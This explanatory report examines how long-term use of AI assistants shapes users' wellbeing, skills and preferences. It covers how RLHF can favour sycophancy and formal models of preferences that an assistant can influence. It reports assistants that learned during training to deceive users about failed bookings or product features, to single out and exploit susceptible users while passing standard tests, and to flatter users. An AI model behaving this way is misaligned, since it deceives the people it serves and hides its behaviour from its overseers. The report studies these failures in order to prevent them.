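# How AI assistants affect their users over the long term: dependence, skills and changing preferences

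## What long-term wellbeing means and why satisfaction can miss it

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that answer questions, draft text, give advice and carry out tasks. Many people now use one every day. Researchers study whether months or years of use lead people to want different things, see less of other people, or become less able to do the tasks they hand over. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, designed for friendship, romance or role-play, raise some of the same questions.

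Developers can most easily record short-term satisfaction, which is how much a user likes a reply or conversation at the time, as shown by a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a return visit the next day. Long-term wellbeing is how well the person's life goes over months or years, including their mood, relationships, abilities and control over their own choices.

A user can be satisfied with every conversation and still lose something that matters to her long-term wellbeing. Nadia, an invented example, runs the office of a small building firm. Until last January she took her tax and contract questions to her sister, an accountant, and they talked most weeks. Then she began asking an AI assistant, which answers at once and is usually right. She gives every conversation a thumbs-up, and each one deserves it. A year later, she has cleared an old tax debt and sleeps better than she has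 in years, but she and her sister now speak only on birthdays. The tax questions had given them a reason to call, which neither of them noticed until the calls had stopped.

No single conversation caused Nadia to lose her sister, so no rating could have recorded the loss. Each rating also covered only the reply in front of her, not the phone call she would otherwise have made. Developers' own data have the same gap. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analyzes chats in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, notes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who they would have asked instead. It also describes sycophantic replies, which agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. These replies please at the time but may do harm later. An example is agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely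 gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story.

Mood within a chat is not a much better guide to long-term wellbeing. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) scored the feeling users expressed on a scale from −1 to +1 and compared their first three messages with their last three. People who came for coaching, counselling, company or relationship advice tended to end slightly more positive than they began. Some of that rise may occur because people state the problem first and discuss it more calmly afterwards. Anthropic did not follow individual users over time and claimed no lasting benefit.

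### Three accounts of wellbeing

Whether Nadia's year went well overall depends partly on what wellbeing is, and philosophers have three standard answers. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. Nadia worries less and sleeps more, so unless she is lonelier than she lets on, a hedonist would call the year a gain. Desire accounts hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list accounts hold that certain goods, usually including friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. On this last view, Nadia has lost something that matters to her wellbeing, even if she never misses it.

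Desire accounts have a special difficulty with a preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants or chooses, here one that follows from using an assistant. Last January Nadia wanted to be close to her sister, and would have been sorry to learn that they would soon speak twice a year. By December she wants quiet evenings and quick answers, and she has both. In this respect the year went badly by her January wants and fine by her December wants, and a desire account alone gives no reason to prefer one set of wants to the other. Because changing people's wants to fit their circumstances also counts as satisfying them, an assistant would do very well on this account if it taught its users to want more of whatever assistants supply.

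Desire theorists usually respond by counting only the wants a person would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly. That helps if Nadia drifted away because of a mistake, such as an obliging assistant wrongly confirming her suspicion that her sister found her tiresome. It helps less if she knows everything relevant and simply likes her new life. A desire theorist also can't just favor her earlier preferences, because friends, books and jobs change people's tastes all the time. Someone who takes up running at an assistant's suggestion has also changed their preferences, probably for the better.

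Hedonism and objective lists handle this better because their standards don't change when a person's wants do, but they have other problems. A hedonist has to rely largely on what people report, and a person who has grown used to less company may give the same answer on a loneliness questionnaire as before. With an objective list, someone has to write the list and then tell Nadia that she is worse off when she says she isn't.

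Researchers mostly study wellbeing without choosing a theory of it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, narrowed emotional wellbeing to loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use". Loneliness concerns how life feels, while time with other people would belong on an objective list, so these measures already draw on two theories. They are a reasonable choice for a study of feelings, but they leave out what people can do unaided and what they have come to want, and Nadia's case suggests that both matter. The long-term outcomes to follow are therefore a person's preferences, social ties and abilities, any one of which can change while the other two stay the same.

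### Reliance, dependence, offloading and deskilling

People who worry about these changes often call them "brain rot", a phrase that goes back to Thoreau's *Walden*. The term covers several things that need separate names.

Reliance is regular use of an assistant for a task, and it may be harmless or useful. For example, a man who has moved abroad for two years relies completely on an assistant to translate his landlord's letters. If the service went down for a week, he would be annoyed and ask a neighbour. He has lost no ability, because he could never read the language, and he has given up nothing he cared about.

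Emotional dependence means needing the assistant for comfort or company and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. How much someone uses the assistant is a poor guide to how emotionally dependent they are. A programmer may send two hundred messages a day and feel only irritated during an outage, while someone who writes only at bedtime may be distressed by a night without a reply.

Cognitive offloading is using a tool to do mental work that a person would otherwise do, such as writing a shopping list or asking an assistant to summarise a contract. One possible consequence is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, Nadia used to write firm, polite letters to late-paying clients, but after a year of delegating them she finds that she can't. If she had never learned to write them, she would have lost no skill, but she might have missed the chance to gain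 one. A student who lets an assistant do the exercises can miss that chance too, and a study that tests only for lost skills would not detect the harm.

Taking the assistant away is a rough way to tell these conditions apart. A user who merely relies on it is inconvenienced, one who is emotionally dependent on it is distressed, and one who has lost skills does the job worse than they did before they started delegating it. Usage logs don't show these effects because they only cover the time a person spends using the product.

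### How many people use assistants, and for what

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, puts the number of users at more than 1 billion, and *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 1.2 billion a week by December. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Many people use more than one assistant, so adding the ChatGPT and Gemini totals would count some people twice.

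In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 51% of American adults said they did not use chatbots at all, while 24% said they used them daily and 4% "almost constantly".

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and activity up to the end of May 2026, so only people who joined in the first six weeks or so had reached six months. This is evidence of growing reliance, but we can't tell from message counts whether any of it is dependence.

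Most ChatGPT use is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop for a while, cites a breakdown of messages by Chatterji and colleagues: 28.8% practical guidance, 24.4% seeking information, 23.9% writing, and 1.9% relationships or personal reflection. Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data in which the work share on consumer accounts kept falling until December 2025. Messages unrelated to work include requests for recipes and homework help as well as personal problems, so the trend does not show that people are confiding more.

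Anthropic's 2025 analysis classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, meaning personal exchanges prompted by an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic's 2026 analysis found that users sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, but that category includes questions about careers, health and money, so the two figures do not show that affective use doubled.

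Surveys of people give much larger numbers than counts of messages. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Smaller shares use them for medical advice (20%), emotional support or advice (10%) and companionship (4%). The figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Since about half of adults don't use chatbots, the 10% who use them for emotional support or advice are roughly a fifth of chatbot users. This use is more common among young adults, as the title of Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates.

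The share of people who ask for comfort can be much larger than the share of messages that do. A person who asks for comfort once a month and for spreadsheet formulas every day counts in Pew's 10% but adds very little to the share of messages. That small share is still a good reason to study ordinary, practical use first, because people spend most of their hours with assistants on it. Nadia's case is an example of such use, since she never confided in her assistant.

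### How to read the studies

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance. With enough people, this spreads every other difference (age, temperament, a recent divorce) about evenly between the groups, so the treatment probably caused any gap that appears afterwards. Phang and colleagues ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people used differently configured versions of ChatGPT, some with text and some with voice. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers randomised, which was the model and the instructions to participants. They only observed total time spent. Their finding that very heavy use went together with signs of dependence is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

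A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, with or without random assignment. Phang and colleagues also tracked around 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, but nobody assigned them to use it heavily. If loneliness and use rise together in such data, the assistant may be making people lonely, lonely people may be turning to it, or something else, such as a house move, may be causing both. Knowing which came first narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle which is right. Trials are better at identifying causes, but the ones above typically last two or four weeks, too short to capture a change like Nadia's, whose calls to her sister took a year to die out.

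Researchers report the size of an effect in standard deviations so that they can compare results from different questionnaires. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose scores on a loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group averages 38 at the end of a trial while the other averages 40. Then d is 2/10, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the less lonely group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Zhao and colleagues measured a drop in loneliness of 0.10 when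 people gave up assistants, about half the effect in this example.

A small average change can matter a good deal when a billion people use the product. It can also hide large changes in a few people. An average change of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone shifts by that amount, or that one person in ten shifts by a full standard deviation and the rest don't change. The second pattern is plausible here because Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

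A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. With 300 people in each group and one measurement per person, the interval extends about 0.16 either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.2 then has a range of 0.04 to 0.36, which excludes zero, while an estimate of 0.1 has a range of −0.06 to 0.26. Researchers would report the second result as "no significant effect", though it is as compatible with an effect of 0.2 as with none. Larger groups narrow the range. Measuring each person before and after also narrows it, which is how a trial of 625 people like the one by Zhao and colleagues could detect an effect as small as 0.10.

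## How training on user approval can favour short-term appeal

Developers count thumbs-up ratings to measure satisfaction, and they also train assistants on these ratings and similar judgements. The gap between satisfaction and wellbeing can therefore affect how an assistant behaves, as well as making developers' statistics misleading.

### From ratings to behaviour

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first shows people a prompt with two replies and asks which is better. Suppose Nadia has drafted a furious email to a client who pays late, and asks the assistant whether to send it. Reply A calls the email firm and fully justified. Reply B warns that she will probably lose the client if she sends it, and suggests a calmer version. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A.

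The developer then fits a preference model, which gives every reply a score in such a way that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, predicts a 70–30 split.

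Finally, the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this step. Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If the assistant used to give A and B equally often, then at β = 1 it gives A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. At β = 3 it gives A 93% of the time, so only 7% of users get the warning that 30% of raters wanted.

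The record of this comparison contains a prompt, two replies and a choice. If Nadia sends the email and the client leaves a month later, nobody goes back and changes the recorded choice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". Recording later outcomes doesn't easily fix it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-assignment problem: data on later outcomes are rare and noisy, so it is hard to work out which reply was responsible, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful.

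The same arithmetic can also reduce flattery. If 70 raters had preferred the warning, training would have made the assistant more candid than the average rater. So a lot depends on how often preference models give higher scores to agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, or had the user challenge the assistant's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Choosing the top-scoring reply from a larger batch made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. These questions had right answers, though, and the experiment doesn't show what the share would be for a question like Nadia's.

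Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons are especially prone to the bias, because users who click them are always rating replies to their own messages. Users may also approve of replies that make decisions for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis in which such "disempowering" conversations could earn higher approval than others.

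### Training on users' own ratings

In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each of four settings, the model learned a harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, told users that failed bookings had gone through, played down the risks of things users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views.

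In the first of these settings, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Having a second model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip instead.

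The experiments used only simulated users, whose ratings were of the kind likely to encourage harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of susceptible users, if such users exist and rate responses as assumed. They do not measure how many such users there are.

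On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

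The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said "we focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of past chats, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

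The update's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reaction. It later described this as the wrong call. OpenAI had used user approval both to train the model and to justify the launch, so the user trial was unlikely to reveal a bias that it shared with the training signal.

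Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model to predict which replies users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in whether training gave this prediction no weight, a little or more. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the second and third versions received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the first, though users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. The two versions' scores for helpfulness, from a separate preference model trained on expert raters' choices, fell by 4% and 16%.

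The replies became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The word "bye" also became more common, appearing in 2.8% of the most heavily trained version's replies, up from 0.7%. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so training had led the assistant to say goodbye more often, sometimes several times in a row to a user who was still typing.

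Bubbly farewells and flattery are much milder than the behaviour Williams and colleagues saw in simulation. But Han and colleagues report averages over very large numbers of prompts, and OpenAI's trial also relied on aggregate figures. Such figures would probably look fine even if an assistant treated 2% of users badly and pleased the rest.

### The precedent of recommender systems

Social media companies faced a version of this problem years earlier. Their recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next, learn mostly from engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would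 take the bowl away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's benefit. After each item there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one without thinking. Each item is worth v on average while the considered self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, then on average:

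items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a user with no impulsive pull (p = 0) views 10 items and gains 10 units of benefit. If the platform finds content that is harder to stop viewing and p rises to 0.8, the user views 14 items but gains only 6 units. At p = 10/11, the user views 20 items and gains nothing. If p rises further, the user's considered self decides that a visit isn't worth it and stays away, so a platform that steadily increases engagement may suddenly lose its heaviest users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the value of p that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

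Suppose instead that the platform improves its content, so that q rises to 0.95 while p stays at zero. The user again views 20 items on average but this time gains 20, and the platform's logs show the same average session length in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform's only aim is to benefit its users, so the result comes from treating what people do as evidence of what they want.

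A thumbs-up is better evidence of what a user wants than a long session, because it is at least a judgement. An audit of Twitter gives some idea of how much better. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, then asked the users which ones they wanted to see. Users preferred the engagement-ranked tweets slightly overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations, and the engagement ranking had favoured angrier ones.

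Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The re-ranking was exploratory and used only about 20 tweets per person, so it is weak evidence of what a whole platform would look like. Still, it suggests that asking people what they want, rather than watching what they do, removes some angry and hostile content but still caters to their taste for agreement, which sycophancy also appeals to.

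### Rating after the consequences

Another remedy is to ask for ratings later, once the rater knows how the advice turned out. A rater who judges advice immediately is partly predicting its outcome, so the assistant can raise its score by making the rater more optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove that incentive with hindsight feedback. A simulated shopper asks an assistant about three products and then buys one or none. Another model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the shopper needed, and the rater judges the conversation after seeing the result. A simulated outcome is enough because the assistant's claims don't affect it, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

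Assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that the products lacked. Shoppers' satisfaction rose during training, but their results got worse. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 real people, who rated the conversation before and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
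|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

A developer would normally see only the top row, and could not infer the other three from it. This makes the study the clearest demonstration so far that satisfaction can hide a large difference in benefit. Hindsight was also easy to use here because the products had fixed features, each shopper had one stated requirement, and the outcome was known within minutes. Applying the method to the case of Nadia's sister would require simulating a year of two people's lives. A hindsight rater may also have changed in the meantime. If Nadia has come to like her quiet evenings, she might approve of the advice that led to them.

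Evidence on delayed ratings in ordinary use is limited. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues, 2026), eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations, then asked again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Across the 71 conversations with both ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. Trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). The study had only eight participants, most of them students asking about homework, so its results do little more than justify a larger study.

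### When approval is a good guide

Developers don't train on user approval alone. OpenAI says it also considers correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model gives feedback by judging replies against written principles. Shapira and colleagues see explicit rules and feedback from models as ways to avoid inheriting raters' biases.

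This reply is more convincing about flattery, which a rule can forbid even when users like it, than about short-sightedness. A model that judges a response as soon as it appears has no more information than a person would about how things will turn out. The raters that taught Liang and colleagues' assistants to exaggerate were language models, which stood in for shoppers and judged responses immediately. Williams and colleagues gave one of their filtering models a set of written principles, but that filter too was only partly effective.

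The other objection is that what satisfies users usually benefits them too. Anderson and colleagues, who want developers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, accept that preference training works well when people can judge success at once, as with working code or a clear explanation. Most ChatGPT use is practical, so people can probably judge success this way in a large share of cases. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together. They also found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, although a return visit is itself a sign of short-term satisfaction. Shapira and colleagues designed their tests to push preference models towards favouring agreement, but correction still scored higher than agreement on most prompts.

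Approval training is therefore riskiest when the results of an answer come late and the pleasant answer differs from the useful one, as with Nadia's furious email. The answers to her tax questions were good, so neither a rule against flattery nor a later rating of those answers would have caught what she lost by asking.

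## The formal problem of preferences that an assistant can change

"Give people what they want" is a clear instruction only if their wants stay the same. Nadia's wants changed over the year, partly because of her assistant's quick answers. An assistant trying to satisfy her could aim at the wants she had in January or the ones she has in December, and its own behaviour helps shape the December ones.

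*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant has to disobey one of these instructions. Suppose a developer had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more in the end than pressing her to eat well. It would soothe her, and she would eat what she likes and be truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified. Even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice wants at every moment, it would still need a rule for which moment's preferences to follow.

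### A model in which wants can change

Engineers often model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The reward function never changes, so an MDP has no obvious way to represent a user whose preferences change.

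Carroll and colleagues add one and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether Nadia has paid her tax bill. The state at step t is s_t.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and θ_t is the one she is in at step t. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
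- A is the set of actions open to the assistant. The action at step t is a_t, and doing nothing is usually one of the options.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that the world and the person move to a particular pair of next states. Influence enters here, because the assistant's action can affect θ_{t+1}.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

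R_θ can score a step that happens while the person is in a cognitive state other than θ. People do have preferences about what should happen when they are in a different state. For example, someone on her way to a party may ask a friend to take her car keys at midnight, whatever she says by then. A simpler model would include θ in the state of an ordinary MDP and use one reward function. But the natural way to do that is to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment, which assumes that those are the preferences that should count.

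Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. The designer then has to decide whose judgement counts by picking a function U(ξ) that gives a single score to a whole history ξ of states, cognitive states and actions.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts with a low opinion of conspiracy theories. At each step, the assistant can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original opinion. Bob's original self scores each showing at −100, his believing self scores it at +100, and, for simplicity, both score inaction at 0.

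The most natural objective is to add up Bob's own score at each step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. If the assistant always shows him conspiracy theories, original Bob judges the first showing and the believer judges the other H − 1:

total = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses the assistant 100 points over one step and breaks even over two. Over three or more, it scores higher than leaving him alone. This would still be true if original Bob gave inaction 10 points a step instead of 0. Over ten steps, the assistant earns 800 points. Bob would score those same ten steps at −1,000 before the change and +1,000 after it.

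A defender of real-time reward can reply that Bob had one bad moment and nine good ones, and should have scored the first showing lower if he minded it so much. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believer could then raise his own scores in return, starting a bidding war. They also point out that adding the scores assumes a common scale for a person's judgements before and after a change of mind, which nobody has shown how to build.

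Another of their examples is more damaging. A person scores the assistant's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after being influenced, so her two selves have no disagreement to resolve. But over ten steps, inaction earns the assistant 50 points, while influencing her until the last step and then stopping earns 185, because influence makes her score both options higher.

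### Why changing the horizon is not enough

To say that an assistant influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the person's preferences with how they would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it makes the preferences develop differently from that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so it can apply even when the assistant has no plan to change anyone.

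Bob's example suggests that long horizons are dangerous, and a theorem in the same paper generalises this. It covers a finite world without chance events, in which a person can move from her original preferences to new ones but never back. Suppose that after the change the assistant can earn a higher average real-time reward per step than it could under any policy that leaves her original preferences alone. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her preferences. This is because the assistant loses reward only once by changing them but gains reward at every step afterwards. If the change loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step, the assistant recovers the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem concerns the best possible policies, which training may never produce, and it applies to good changes as much as bad ones.

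A shorter horizon prevents some influence. An assistant that plans over five steps cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten, and it may not have time to regain the reward it loses by starting a quicker one. But a short horizon also hides harm that comes later. For example, a reader who is shown clickbait clicks now and trusts the website less afterwards, but a system that looks one step ahead counts only the click. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is the worse choice up to five steps, the better choice from six to fifteen, and the worse choice again from sixteen on, so neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon is always safer.

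It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender that chooses one video at a time may do so by predicting how long the whole session will last. Each time the company retrains the predictor on new sessions, its predictions reflect what the previous version led people to do later. Carroll and colleagues prove that with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the best long-horizon policy. The same could happen if a developer picked each of an assistant's replies by its predicted effect on whether the user comes back next week.

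### Eight rules for whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which has some intuitive appeal.

| Objective | What it rewards | Best policy for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at that step | Influence him if H is more than 2 | Pays the assistant to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Influence him, even with H = 1 | Ignores every earlier objection |
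| Initial reward | Every step, as the person judged such things at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he starts as one | Locks in old preferences, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Every step, by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | Leave him alone | Cannot improve on how preferences would develop anyway, and can still cause bad influence |
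| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would have done | Leave him alone | Rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, as the person judges it now | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he already is one | Rewards clickbait and gives up useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Every step, as judged by one chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Someone has to choose the self |
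| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without costing another | Leave him alone | Any self can veto, so often only inaction survives |

Real training methods match these objectives only roughly. For example, training on human feedback resembles optimizing final reward if we count each word as a step, and optimizing myopic reward if we count each whole reply as a step.

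One problem with initial reward is that it can lock in the wants a person had at the start. It looks safe because an assistant that serves those wants seems to have no reason to change them. Charlie, another of the paper's characters, uses a therapy chatbot whose developer recorded his preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, which he would otherwise have come to question. Updating the record may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has held in place will report the same ones again.

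Optimizing initial reward can also make people lose the preferences it is based on. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The best policy under initial reward pushes him to become one and keeps him one, even though he dislikes every step as a poet. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet.

An assistant can slow people down without any reward for doing so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model people whose assistants keep a running picture of their values and pull them towards it. Call the person's values V, the assistant's picture of them M, and the values that would best suit current circumstances E. Leaving out social influence and chance, at each step:

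M changes by λ(V − M)

V changes by w(E − V) + α(M − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and α is the strength of the assistant's pull. If circumstances drift at a steady rate v, then under these rules the person ends up trailing behind them by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). Without an assistant, α is zero and she trails by v/w. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, she trails three times as far. A faster-updating assistant, with λ = 0.4, reduces that to one and a half times. People in the model keep using an assistant as long as its picture matches them, so they may never see a reason to stop. However, both the size of the pull and the idea that one set of values suits the circumstances best are assumptions.

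ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable), Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, works well in the case of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either one. Such agreement is rare. The rule also gives a veto to every self that some policy could produce, including selves that only manipulation would bring about. If an assistant could turn Nadia into someone who objects to all tax advice, that imaginary Nadia could stop it from answering the real Nadia's tax questions.

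Carroll and colleagues' strongest evidence against a universal formula is the example of Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising anyway, she becomes energetic, is glad of the nudges, and would want them even when she is tired. Her example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, although others would say it should respect Diana's wish to rest. A formula that uses only the states, actions and scores has to treat the two cases the same way, so a designer who wants to treat them differently has to add something else.

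One possible test for whether an assistant should follow a change in someone's preferences is what caused it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that developers should follow a change when it is "legitimate", for example when it reflects a well-formed preference. A change that comes from overlooking some of the information might not count. On this view, developers need to know why someone changed their mind as well as what they now think.

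### Adaptive preferences and changing selves

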